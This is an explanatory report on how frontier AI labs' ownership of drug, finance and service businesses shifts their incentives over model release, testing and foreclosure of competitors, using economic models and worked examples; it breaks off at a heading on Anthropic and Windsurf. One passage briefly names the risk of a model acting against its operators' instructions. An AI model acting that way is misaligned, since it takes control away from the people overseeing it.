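# How owning drug, finance and defence businesses changes the safety incentives of frontier AI labs

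## What it means for an AI lab to own businesses that use its models

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These labs mostly sell access to their models, and the buyers decide how to use them. Some labs now also own, or share an owner with, businesses that use their models, in fields including drug development, securities trading and military contracting.

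Owning these businesses matters for safety because it could affect choices a lab makes about its models whose consequences fall largely on other people. The release decision covers when, to whom and with what safeguards the lab makes a model available outside the company. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access checks that limit what users can do. Evaluation disclosure is what the lab tells outsiders about its tests of a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour. Both choices depend on the lab's risk appetite, which is the chance and size of harm it accepts in return for a given gain. A lab that only sells access to its models weighs these choices against its sales. If it also owns a drug company, it has that company's profits to consider too, which could make it more cautious or less. Many of these ties are only a year or two old, so there is little direct evidence, and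 much of the argument relies on economic theory and the record of older industries.

### What a lab makes and how it earns money

Training produces a model, a very large set of numbers that computers in a data centre use to turn a request into text, program code or a series of actions. Labs charge for access to their models in two main ways. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for an application such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A company that builds a model into its own software sends requests to the lab's servers and pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. OpenAI has since added advertising, which was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after its launch, according to Caixin's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026).

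Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus for its October 2026 share offering (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. The company's products are a platform for companies that build their own tools, a coding agent called Claude Code and an agent for office work called Claude Cowork. Rijo's second article on the filing, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026), reported that business users who do not write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average.

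That last figure helps explain why labs are interested in owning more. Labs charge for their models by the month or by the word, and have no claim on what customers produce with them. A chemist who finds a valuable drug with a model's help pays the same rates as one who finds nothing.

### Upstream, downstream and vertical integration

Vertical integration means common ownership or control of an upstream and a downstream business. Here, the upstream business makes the model, and the downstream business uses it to make something else. This report focuses on downstream operations with their own line of business, such as a drug programme or a trading desk. A broader use of the term would also cover Claude Code, which Anthropic builds on its own model, and by that standard every lab with a chatbot has been integrated from the start. This report leaves those products out because they are mainly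 ways of selling the model.

A lab could also expand in other ways. Buying another frontier lab would be horizontal integration, and the main effect would be to remove a competitor. Buying a supplier of what it needs for training, above all chips and data centres, would be vertical integration too, but upstream rather than downstream. Labs have usually secured computing power by contract instead, as Anthropic did with SpaceX in 2026. A lab that bought a business unrelated to its own, such as a vineyard, would become a conglomerate.

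General-purpose models blur the line between a conglomerate and a vertically integrated company, because even a vineyard can use a chatbot to write letters. A sensible test is whether the business would earn noticeably less without the lab's model. By this test, a drug programme built around the model counts as downstream, but the vineyard does not.

Labs are also making deals with different kinds of companies. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped the relationships among 25 leading companies in the AI supply chain, covering all 300 pairs. The labs' most notable ties then were with cloud companies, and most were partnerships rather than mergers. The deals of 2025 and 2026 described below are with companies that use the labs' models.

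### Degrees of tie

A lab can charge an unrelated business by the word to use its models, run a business as one of its own departments, or choose one of several arrangements in between. These arrangements differ in who takes the business's profit, who bears its losses and who decides what it does. The table shows the usual pattern, though a contract can change it.

| Tie | Who takes the profit | Who bears the loss | Who decides |
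|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, buying access on standard terms | The customer; the lab gets its fee | The customer | The customer runs the business, the lab sets the terms of access |
| Research partnership, a contract for joint work | Mostly the partner, less any royalty or milestone payment | Mostly the partner; the lab risks staff time | Both, within the project |
| Minority stake, less than half of the shares | All owners, by shareholding | All owners, up to what they put in | The other owners, unless the lab has a veto |
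| Joint venture, a company that several partners found | The partners, in agreed shares | The partners, in agreed shares | The partners, under the founding agreement |
| Common parent, one owner of both lab and business | The parent | The parent | The parent |
| Subsidiary, a separate company that the lab controls | The lab and any outside investors | The same, up to what they put in | The lab, through the subsidiary's board |
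| In-house programme, a part of the lab itself | The lab | The lab, with everything it owns | The lab's management |

The American drug maker Amgen uses OpenAI's life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, and belongs near the top of the table, although the Amgen executive quoted on OpenAI's product page calls the relationship a "unique collaboration". The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is a research partner that agreed with OpenAI to analyse complex datasets and look for promising drug candidates, as Fierce Biotech reported in *OpenAI launches biotech-specific AI model dubbed GPT-Rosalind*. In December 2025, OpenAI took a minority stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and builds accounting and IT service firms. Anthropic's joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, announced in May 2026, installs Claude in mid-sized companies.

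Some AI labs share an owner with another business. Alphabet is the parent of both Google DeepMind and the drug developer Isomorphic Labs. DeepSeek shares an owner with the trading firm High-Flyer, as xAI does with the rocket company SpaceX. A lab can also own a business as a subsidiary. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought the biotech startup Coefficient Bio in April 2026 for roughly $400 million. Anthropic also has an in-house programme, a biological research lab that it announced that September.

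Selling to customers and working with research partners are not vertical integration, but the arrangements in the last three rows of the table are. A minority stake or joint venture counts as vertical integration if the lab can overrule the other owners.

Even inside one company, the people who make a decision may not be the ones who gain or lose from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of stock. A trust holds one class, which lets it elect a majority of the board. A company of the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither class has any economic rights. Large profits or losses at the biology lab would instead affect the value of the ordinary shares, whose public holders have very little say over whether the company runs such a lab.

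### Orchestra Bio as a test of the definition

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio for an undisclosed price. Orchestra makes software agents that scientists at drug companies can use to monitor studies, track timelines and flag likely delays. OpenAI is combining the company with Rosalind, its models and tools for life-sciences research. OpenAI says a new medicine takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the selection of a biological target to approval in the United States.

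OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra is vertical integration, because Orchestra uses AI models to make another product. But Orchestra sells software tools to drug makers and owns no drugs, so Axios was only partly right to headline the deal as a sign that the AI race was moving into drug development. If a customer's compound fails in its final trial, the customer loses its investment, while OpenAI loses at most a software contract. OpenAI also has no patent to earn money from if the compound succeeds.

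Owning drugs and owning research software can give a lab different incentives. A lab with its own drugs competes with the drug companies that rent its model. OpenAI, which owns Orchestra, instead competes with other sellers of research software and has good reason to keep drug companies happy. A count of "AI labs entering pharma" that includes both kinds of business will therefore overstate how much labs depend financially on the success of medicines.

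### Stakes and ventures in service firms

Labs have gone further into business services than into most other industries, usually alongside investment firms. The three largest arrangements belong in different rows of the table, although they look similar in press coverage.

OpenAI's tie to Thrive Holdings is the loosest of these. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would place research, product and engineering teams inside Thrive Holdings' companies, beginning with accounting and IT services. GMX's *OpenAI adds to circular deals by taking stake in Thrive Holdings* describes a minority stake of undisclosed size. OpenAI paid no cash for it. OpenAI supplies models, services and staff, and may receive part of Thrive Holdings' future returns, according to AIChief's *OpenAI’s stake in Thrive Holdings deepens ties*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. Unlike Orchestra, Thrive Holdings' companies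 work in the sector itself. Crete, for example, sells accounting services, and OpenAI gains if it sells more of them. The deal therefore takes OpenAI further into a trade than the Orchestra purchase did, but it gives OpenAI much less control and falls short of vertical integration.

Thrive Capital, the investment firm that set up Thrive Holdings, is also one of OpenAI's largest investors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). Because one investor has money on both sides, it is harder to tell how much of the firms' demand for OpenAI's products is independent. ARY News' *OpenAI acquires stake in investor Thrive Holdings* reports that a Thrive spokesperson rejected the charge of circularity and said the arrangement met a real need in the market.

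OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) states that it owns a majority of the company and controls it, which makes the company a subsidiary with outside investors rather than a joint venture. The company has 19 partners, including the private equity firm TPG and the consultancy McKinsey, and more than $4 billion of initial investment. Its engineers work inside client organisations and connect OpenAI's models to the clients' data and processes. It planned to start with about 150 specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI had agreed to buy, and to spend part of its money on buying more firms.

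The division of losses supports the same conclusion. The investors have a guaranteed return of 17.5% a year for five years, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026). If the guarantee covers the whole $4 billion, it comes to about $700 million a year. Investors with this guarantee are more like lenders than partners, so OpenAI would bear most of the risk of a bad year.

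Anthropic's venture is the clearest joint venture of the three. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) puts it at $1.5 billion. The founders' press release, Anthropic (2026), describes a standalone entity with Anthropic staff on its team. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how the partners divide the shares or votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether it controls the venture. Like Orchestra, the venture sells tools for a trade rather than practising it. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices, where the engineers would build software for documentation and billing codes while the doctors keep treating patients.

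Anthropic's joint venture has put it in competition with companies it works with. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the venture as a direct rival to the world's largest consulting firms. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC all belong to Anthropic's partner network and bring Claude to their own clients. Anthropic says the partners serve the largest enterprises and the new firm serves mid-sized ones. That division may hold, but nothing in the announcement binds the venture to it.

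### Why companies integrate

The general theory of why one company buys another explains what a lab expects to gain from buying a business, and so what it would risk losing, though the theory hardly covers safety.

The oldest argument for common ownership is that it avoids double mark-ups. When a lab and a downstream firm both have some power over price, each adds its own margin, and the final price ends up higher than the one that would maximise their combined profit. Suppose that at a price of *p* dollars customers buy 100 − *p* units of a service, that each unit costs the lab $20 in computing, and that the downstream firm has no other costs. A single owner would maximise (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*) by charging $60, selling 40 units and making $1,600. If the two are separate and the lab charges the firm *w* per unit, the firm's best price is (100 + *w*)/2, at which it sells (100 − *w*)/2 units.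 The lab therefore maximises (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2 by setting *w* at $60. Customers are worse off, because they now pay $80 and buy only 20 units. The lab makes $800 and the firm $400, which together is $400 less than the single owner would make.

A lab creates this problem when it charges a mark-up on metered access. It can easily fix the problem without a merger by charging $20 per unit plus a fixed annual fee, which the two sides can negotiate. Where several labs sell similar models, competition also keeps the lab's mark-up small. Double mark-ups are therefore a weak reason for a lab to buy a drug company, unless something prevents the two sides from agreeing on a better contract.

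Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that using a market has costs, such as finding a partner, negotiating and enforcing the deal, and that a company takes over an activity when doing it in-house is cheaper. Oliver Williamson added in the 1970s that these costs become serious once one side has made an investment that is worth little outside the relationship, because the other side can then demand better terms. A company that has rebuilt its research around one lab's model is in this position. Rijo found that the risks listed in Anthropic's prospectus include changes to usage limits and the retirement of models on which customers have built their work.

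In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed a theory of ownership based on the idea that no contract can foresee everything, so an asset's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. Buying the other party's assets therefore protects the buyer's investments, but it gives the seller less reason to invest, since the seller can no longer leave and take the results. If a lab buys a biotech firm, for example, the firm's scientists may try less hard. The theory also applies to events that a supply contract will rarely cover in full. Suppose tests show that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, and the lab wants to block much of what the model can do in biology. If a separately owned drug company relies on the model, it bears part of the cost of the lab's decision. Under common ownership, the owner who decides bears the whole cost.

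Labs talk more about learning from how their models are used. OpenAI expects its Deployment Company to learn faster which solutions work and to reuse them with other clients. Joshua Kushner, who runs Thrive Holdings, said in OpenAI's announcement that the firms it buys offer "real-world data that can help improve models on specific tasks". Both remarks come from parties to the deals, and neither had results to show at the time. The idea is still plausible, because a lab that owns a business can use its data without having to ask a customer for it. A contract can in principle give a lab its customers' data, but customers will hesitate to share their most useful records with a supplier that also serves their rivals.

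Aguirre tentatively suggests further reasons for AI companies to keep work in-house, mainly with the links between labs, cloud companies and chip makers in mind. These include access to computing power, the high cost of contracting for research, a market too young to have settled ways of doing business, and a wish for secrecy. A company that keeps work in-house can reveal much less about what it can do than one that works with outside partners.

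## What a lab gains and loses by being careful

A safety incentive is how much the person or group making a decision gains or loses by being careful. For example, a lab has an incentive to test a new model for two more months if doing so would leave it richer than releasing the model now.

A lab's incentives are distinct from its values. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind on building AI that benefits everyone, and OpenAI's charter on the danger of a race that leaves too little time for safety. A lab can hold these values and still lose money by acting on them. The penalty for breaking a law is also an incentive, but the legal duty itself is not. If a lab that skips a required test faces a one-in-five chance of a $10 million fine, the law adds $2 million to the expected payoff from testing. Some companies will run the test simply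 because the law requires it.

### The costs and benefits of caution

Caution takes staff time and testing, and sometimes a lab decides not to build a lucrative product. A careful lab can also lose its lead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treat this as the main worry in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, though they admit that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

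Safety research and testing also use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or train stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses a reference scenario in which a lab spends 45% of its computing power on serving customers, 50% on capability research and 5% on safety. Anthropic, which the paper quotes, calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded supply.

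Being careful benefits a lab because customers avoid products they know to be unsafe, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that all three pressures are weaker for AI than for most products, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, there were few AI-specific rules when they wrote, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that incentives are weaker when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and warns that a company which delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less careful competitors. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that caution might still be worthwhile in the long run, because a bad release can damage a company's reputation. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in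 the AI market, so the size of any of these effects is mostly guesswork.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how these costs and benefits combine. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a disaster would cause harm *H*, and further testing would cut its probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The lab bears a share *s* of the harm, through damages, lost sales and the like. Testing takes *T* weeks, and each week of delay costs the lab *c*. A lab that cares only about its own payoff waits if

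*s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *c* × *T*.

Amounts from here on are in millions of dollars. Eight more weeks of testing cost the lab 100 a week, or 800 in total. This cuts the chance of a 200,000 disaster from 2% to 1%, which lowers the expected harm by 2,000. If the lab bears 10% of the harm, waiting saves it only 200, so it releases the model early. Society as a whole would be better off waiting, since it would save 2,000 at a cost of 800. The lab would wait too if it bore more than 40% of the harm.

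This leaves out the people who would have used the model during those eight weeks. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) includes them in an economic model of a very similar choice, in which a firm can release its product at once or test it for one period first. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of *C*. An unsafe one causes harm *D*, of which the firm pays *L*. A firm without rivals prefers the same timing as society only if *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*). If it had to pay for all the harm, it would be too slow to release, because it does not count what consumers lose while they wait.

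Their rule also applies to the example. If users lose as much from the delay as the lab does, society loses 1,600 by waiting and saves 2,000, and the right share for the lab to bear is half. If users lose more than 1,200, the early release is better for society too.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can measure whether eight weeks of testing cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If testing cut it only to 1.9%, society would save 200 and should not wait even if users lost nothing. A lab that is keen to release can easily believe the smaller reduction.

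### How a downstream business changes the calculation

Ownership can affect this decision through three channels: shared delay, shared harm and private use.

Shared delay arises when the business has to wait for the release like everyone else. For example, a subsidiary that sells software built on the new model cannot ship it until the lab approves the model for use outside the company. Suppose the subsidiary loses 50 a week. Eight weeks of testing now cost the owner 1,200 instead of 800, while the harm it avoids is still 200. The lab would have released early even without the subsidiary, but it is now harder to persuade to wait, because it would have to bear more than 60% of the harm before waiting was worthwhile.

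Shared harm, by contrast, encourages caution, because a business can give the lab more to lose. After a disaster involving the lab's model, regulators might halt its drug trials, or a defence ministry might cancel its contracts. If the cost of delay stays at 1,200 but ownership raises the lab's share of the harm from 10% to 65%, waiting saves the lab 1,300. That is more than the delay costs, so the lab waits.

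That is a very large rise, though, with the lab's loss in a disaster going from $20 billion to $130 billion. Losing a business the size of Coefficient Bio, roughly $400 million, would add only 0.2 percentage points to the lab's share of the harm. A small acquisition could make a lab this much more careful only if it also put the rest of the company at risk. Such a rise is more likely for a parent company with several large businesses that depend on public trust, although limited liability means its owners cannot lose more than they have invested.

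Private use means the business can work with the model before the public can, as when a trading desk runs it on the lab's own servers. Suppose the desk earns an extra 700 during the eight weeks because no other trader has the model. The delay then costs the lab a net 100. Even with its original 10% share of the harm, the lab saves 200 by waiting, so it holds back the release. It looks cautious to outsiders, but its own traders are using the model before the tests are finished, unless a rule on in-house use prevents it. Part of the 700 may come from keeping the model away from competitors, which economists call foreclosure and which has nothing to do with safety.

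The private-use result also assumes that in-house use is much safer than public release. That is plausible for dangers such as a stranger asking for help with a weapon, but less plausible for dangers such as a model acting against its operators' instructions. If in-house use keeps half of the risk that testing before any use would have removed, waiting saves the lab only 100, and it no longer has a reason to hold the model back.

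| Case | Cost of delay ($m) | Lab's share of harm | Harm the lab avoids by waiting ($m) | Share above which waiting pays | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No downstream business | 800 | 10% | 200 | 40% | Releases now |
| Shared delay | 1,200 | 10% | 200 | 60% | Releases now |
| Shared delay and shared harm | 1,200 | 65% | 1,300 | 60% | Waits |
| Private use | 100 | 10% | 200 | 5% | Uses the model in-house now, releases it later |

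Ownership can therefore make a lab more or less careful, depending on which of the three effects is strongest, and one company can have all three. A drug programme might use an unreleased model to search for compounds while a sister company that sells research software waits for the public version. Predicting the effect of a particular business would require knowing whether it can use the model before release, how much it earns by doing so and how badly a disaster would hurt it.

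### When rivals are racing too

In the example, a lab loses the same amount for each week of delay. In practice, the loss depends on what other labs do, and economists have built several models of this. None of these models includes a lab that owns a downstream business, so applying their results to ownership takes some inference.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is one of the earliest models of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

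Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity *e* cuts these figures to zero and 60%. A lab that owns a drug company might mind losing more than other labs do, if the winner's model would go to competing drug makers. That would raise *e* and therefore the risk of disaster.

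Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms means more speed and less safety. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between the two while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in the racer's own interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

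Competition can slow a release too. Choi and colleagues find that when pre-release tests are poor and two firms' models tend to share flaws, each firm may wait for the other to release first and see whether the technology is safe. Their analysis assumes that a firm can stop further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption is more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for a leaked method for making a pathogen.

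*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two quantities that ownership can change: what a lab loses by delaying and how much of the harm it bears. In the paper, three labs race through a period in which AI comes to automate research. Under a common rule for all three, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points: 0.25 for impatience, 0.5 because it ignores the danger to the other two labs, and 7.5 because a month's delay makes it less likely to win the market.

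In Gan's main scenario, the race ends in catastrophe 75% of the time, compared with 6% under the common rule. Removing the contest for the market lowers this to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each lab count all the danger from its own research lowers it to 33%. The second change resembles the shared-harm channel, so making labs bear a larger share of the harm could reduce the risk a lot even in a fierce race. The percentages deserve little weight, because the 75% comes from another group's scenario and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. Gan also counts the hazard only by what the labs themselves stand to lose.

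*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives some further support to the shared-harm channel. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Both race when the risk is low, but they hold back without government intervention when it is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh remark that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted society's losses. The same should be true of a lab that stood to lose a drug company as well as its AI business, though they do not study that case.

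*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses the situation closest to that of a lab and its business customers. One company supplies an AI model to several competing firms, which bear the losses when the model gives a customer bad advice or says something offensive. The supplier gains from making the model safer only because it can then charge more for it. With subscription fees, a supplier with half the bargaining power collects half of what its safety work saves the firms, so it may invest too little. If it owned one of the firms, it would keep the whole saving there, which is a point in favour of integration, but it would still collect only part of the saving at the others. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the argument covers everyday errors and barely applies to the disaster in the worked example.

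The effect of private use on safety is harder to predict, because these models differ on whether secrecy makes development safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and *μ* and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when both teams know their own and each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. The difference comes largely from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can slow down or speed up at any point, which is closer to how labs behave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden capability earns nothing until the firm deploys it. A lab with a trading desk could earn money from it straight away, which would presumably make it more tempting to break an agreement to slow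 down. Private use could therefore delay public releases while speeding up development.

### The objection from conviction

The analysis so far assumes that a lab seeks only profit, which many people who work at labs would dispute. Askell and colleagues, who were at OpenAI when they wrote, call the profit-only company "clearly an abstraction". Founders and staff also care about how their products affect other people, and Askell and colleagues think such motives nearly always favour caution. They still use the assumption as a kind of worst case, but warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

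The objection is fair, and the example can account for it. Suppose the lab's leaders would give up as much as 700 of profit to spare other people the extra risk. Without a downstream business, waiting is worth 900 to them, including the 200 that the lab saves for itself, and costs 800, so they wait. If the lab then buys the software subsidiary, the cost of delay rises to 1,200, and the leaders release the model early even though their convictions haven't changed. Had they been willing to give up 1,100, they would have waited in both cases, so whether the purchase changes their decision depends on how much profit they would give up to protect others.

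At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and then studies two firms that would each stop if the other did. If neither firm is confident enough that the other is rational enough to stop, both continue until disaster strikes.

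It is also doubtful that motives other than profit nearly always favour caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and more money immediately, but built up a risk that reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose it. Players also responded to their opponent's choices and to the fear of falling behind. The risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how people weigh harm to others. A founder who is sure that rivals are less careful can also see speed as the responsible choice, and profits from a drug or trading business would make that view easier to hold.

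Owning other businesses is more likely to affect a lab's close decisions, such as whether a model that has passed most of its tests needs another eight weeks of testing, than its firm commitments. If a lab's leaders would never release a model that helps people make pathogens, owning a drug company will not change that.

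## Selling a model to competitors or keeping it from them

If a lab owns a drug programme, the drug companies that want to buy its model are also its competitors. The lab may refuse to sell to them because it wants to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, or because it wants to deny competitors a useful tool. Refusing to supply competitors, or supplying them on worse terms, to help its own business would be foreclosure.

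*A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) traces the legal doctrine of foreclosure to a 1912 US Supreme Court ruling against a group of railways that owned a key bridge over the Mississippi at St Louis and kept other railways off it. A company can also hurt a rival without cutting it off completely. Large US airlines, for example, developed the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. Before a regulator tried to impose equal access in 1984, smaller airlines appeared to pay high fees for a place in these systems, and their flights showed up where agents seldom looked.

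### When refusing a competitor pays

A lab gains by refusing to sell its model to a competitor if four things are true:

1. The model is an important input, so the competitor would do noticeably worse without it.
2. The available substitutes are worse.
3. The lab's own business competes with the buyer, so some of the customers that the buyer loses come to the lab.
4. The profit on those customers is larger than the licence income the lab gives up.

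Some invented numbers, in millions of dollars, show how these fit together. Suppose a lab earns a margin of 40 by licensing its model to a rival drug firm, and the firm would lose 200 in sales without the model. If 30% of those sales move to the lab's own drug business, that business sells 60 more. At a margin of 60% it makes 36, which is less than the 40 in lost licence income, so the lab sells the licence. If half of the sales move, it makes 60 and the lab refuses. In general, refusing pays if

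*d* × *m* × *S* > *L*,

where *S* is the sales the rival loses, *d* is the share of them that moves to the lab's business, *m* is the margin on them and *L* is the lost licence margin. Here the lab refuses if more than a third of the sales would move.

If the rival is the only firm that treats a disease, none of its patients would switch, and the lab would give up 40 in licence income for nothing. The lab also has less reason to withhold the model when the downstream profit is a long way off. Licence income stops at once, while a profit of 60 from a new drug that arrives in 12 years is worth about 19 today at a discount rate of 10% a year. A lab that had to choose between that profit and 40 now would sell the licence. A trading desk that keeps a model from other traders could profit the same day.

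### The Chicago objection and the replies to it

Chicago-school lawyers and economists doubted that companies have much reason to shut out competitors. Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook wrote in 1981 that there is "only one monopoly profit to be made in a chain of production". A lab without competition could collect that profit through its licence fee, so it would not need to own a drug company.

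The objection applies to the example above. Suppose the rival also keeps 60% of its sales revenue before paying the lab, so the model is worth 120 to it. Refusing to license the model earns the lab only 60, even if half the rival's sales move to the lab's own business. If the lab instead licensed the model and raised its margin from 40 to 90, it would earn 30 more than by refusing, and the rival would still keep 30. Refusing therefore makes sense only if something prevents the lab from charging the higher fee. One obstacle is that labs mostly sell access at list prices, which makes it hard to charge one drug company far more than other customers.

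*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990), which quotes Posner and Easterbrook's remark, found a deeper obstacle. A supplier that sells to competing firms cannot easily promise each of them that it will not sell too much to the others. In the earlier example of double mark-ups, with demand of 100 − *p* units and a cost of $20 per unit, the highest possible profit is $1,600, from selling 40 units at $60. Suppose the lab sells 40 units to one firm for their full value of $2,400. It can then earn another $400 by selling 20 more units to a second firm. The extra units push the price down to $40, so the first firm takes in only $1,600 on units it bought for $2,400.

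A sensible firm will expect this and pay less from the start. If each firm worries that the lab will make a private deal with the other, the lab sells about 53 units and makes about $1,420. But if the lab owns one of the firms, every unit it sells to the other lowers the price its own firm can charge, so it supplies only its own firm and makes the full $1,600. Customers then pay $60 instead of about $47. An exclusive contract could in theory do the same, but Hart and Tirole point out that buyers find such contracts hard to monitor and that courts have often been hostile to them. A drug company would have similar trouble checking who else uses a lab's model.

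Janusz Ordover, Garth Saloner and Steven Salop gave a different reply in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (1990). In their analysis, one of two suppliers merges with a downstream firm and stops selling to that firm's rival. The other supplier can then charge the rival more, and the merged company wins customers as the rival's prices rise. But the merged company would be tempted to start selling to the rival again at just below the other supplier's price, and Hart and Tirole criticise economic models that simply assume it can commit itself not to. An AI lab may be unusually able to make that commitment, because once it has announced that a model is too dangerous for most biologists, it can hardly sell the model to a competing drug company just because that company offers a good price.

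Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can benefit without refusing a rival outright. In the earlier case, 30% of the rival's lost sales move to the lab's business and a refusal loses money. If the lab instead raises its fee enough to make up for the lower use, its licence margin stays at 40. If the rival then loses 50 in sales, 15 of them move to the lab's business, which makes an extra 9. Slower service, tighter usage limits or access delayed by a few months could have a similar effect. A lab is therefore more likely to supply competitors on worse terms than to refuse them, and outsiders will find worse terms harder to detect than a refusal.

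### Evidence from cable television and online retail

In *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied pay television, where nobody could claim to be withholding a product for safety reasons. Regional sports networks show local teams' games, and cable companies owned many of these networks. A typical market had one cable company and two satellite rivals, which needed the same games to attract subscribers. US rules then generally made cable companies sell their channels to satellite rivals, but exempted channels that reached distributors over land lines. Cable companies in Philadelphia and San Diego used the exemption to keep local sports from satellite viewers.

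Crawford and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate how households chose what to watch and which service to buy, how distributors set prices, and how they bargained with channels over fees. They then simulated the effects of channels and distributors merging or separating. When the access rules were enforced, integration lowered cable prices by about 1% on average and left consumers better off. Without enforcement, a cable company gained most from excluding its rivals in regions where it already served a large share of households. This fits the licensing example, because a large cable company can expect to gain more of the viewers who leave satellite.

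The study also estimated that integrated companies valued a dollar earned by their other division at only about 80 cents. If a lab valued its drug business's earnings the same way, more than 42% of a rival's lost sales, instead of a third, would have to move to that business before the lab refused to sell the rival its model. The comparison with labs is limited because drug companies can choose among several good models, whereas only one channel can show a local team's games.

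Amazon is a closer match in one respect, since it also supplies businesses that it may later compete with. Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, tracked more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on its site. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell about 3% of them itself. It was more likely to choose products that were already successful, and less likely to choose those that took sellers a lot of effort to grow. Zhu and Liu also found that Amazon's entry discouraged the affected sellers from expanding on the site.

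Amazon did not shut these sellers out, so the study is better evidence on how a supplier chooses which customers to compete with than on foreclosure. A lab could choose similarly, because it can see which customers' use is growing fastest. But competition from a supplier does not always hurt the supplier's customers. When the Chinese retailer JD.com introduced competing products, independent sellers' prices rose by 1.2% on average and their sales volumes by 4.8%, according to research summarised by UCLA Anderson Review. *Friends or foes?*, Zhu's survey of research on this kind of competition, found that its motives and effects vary.

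### Anthropic and Windsurf

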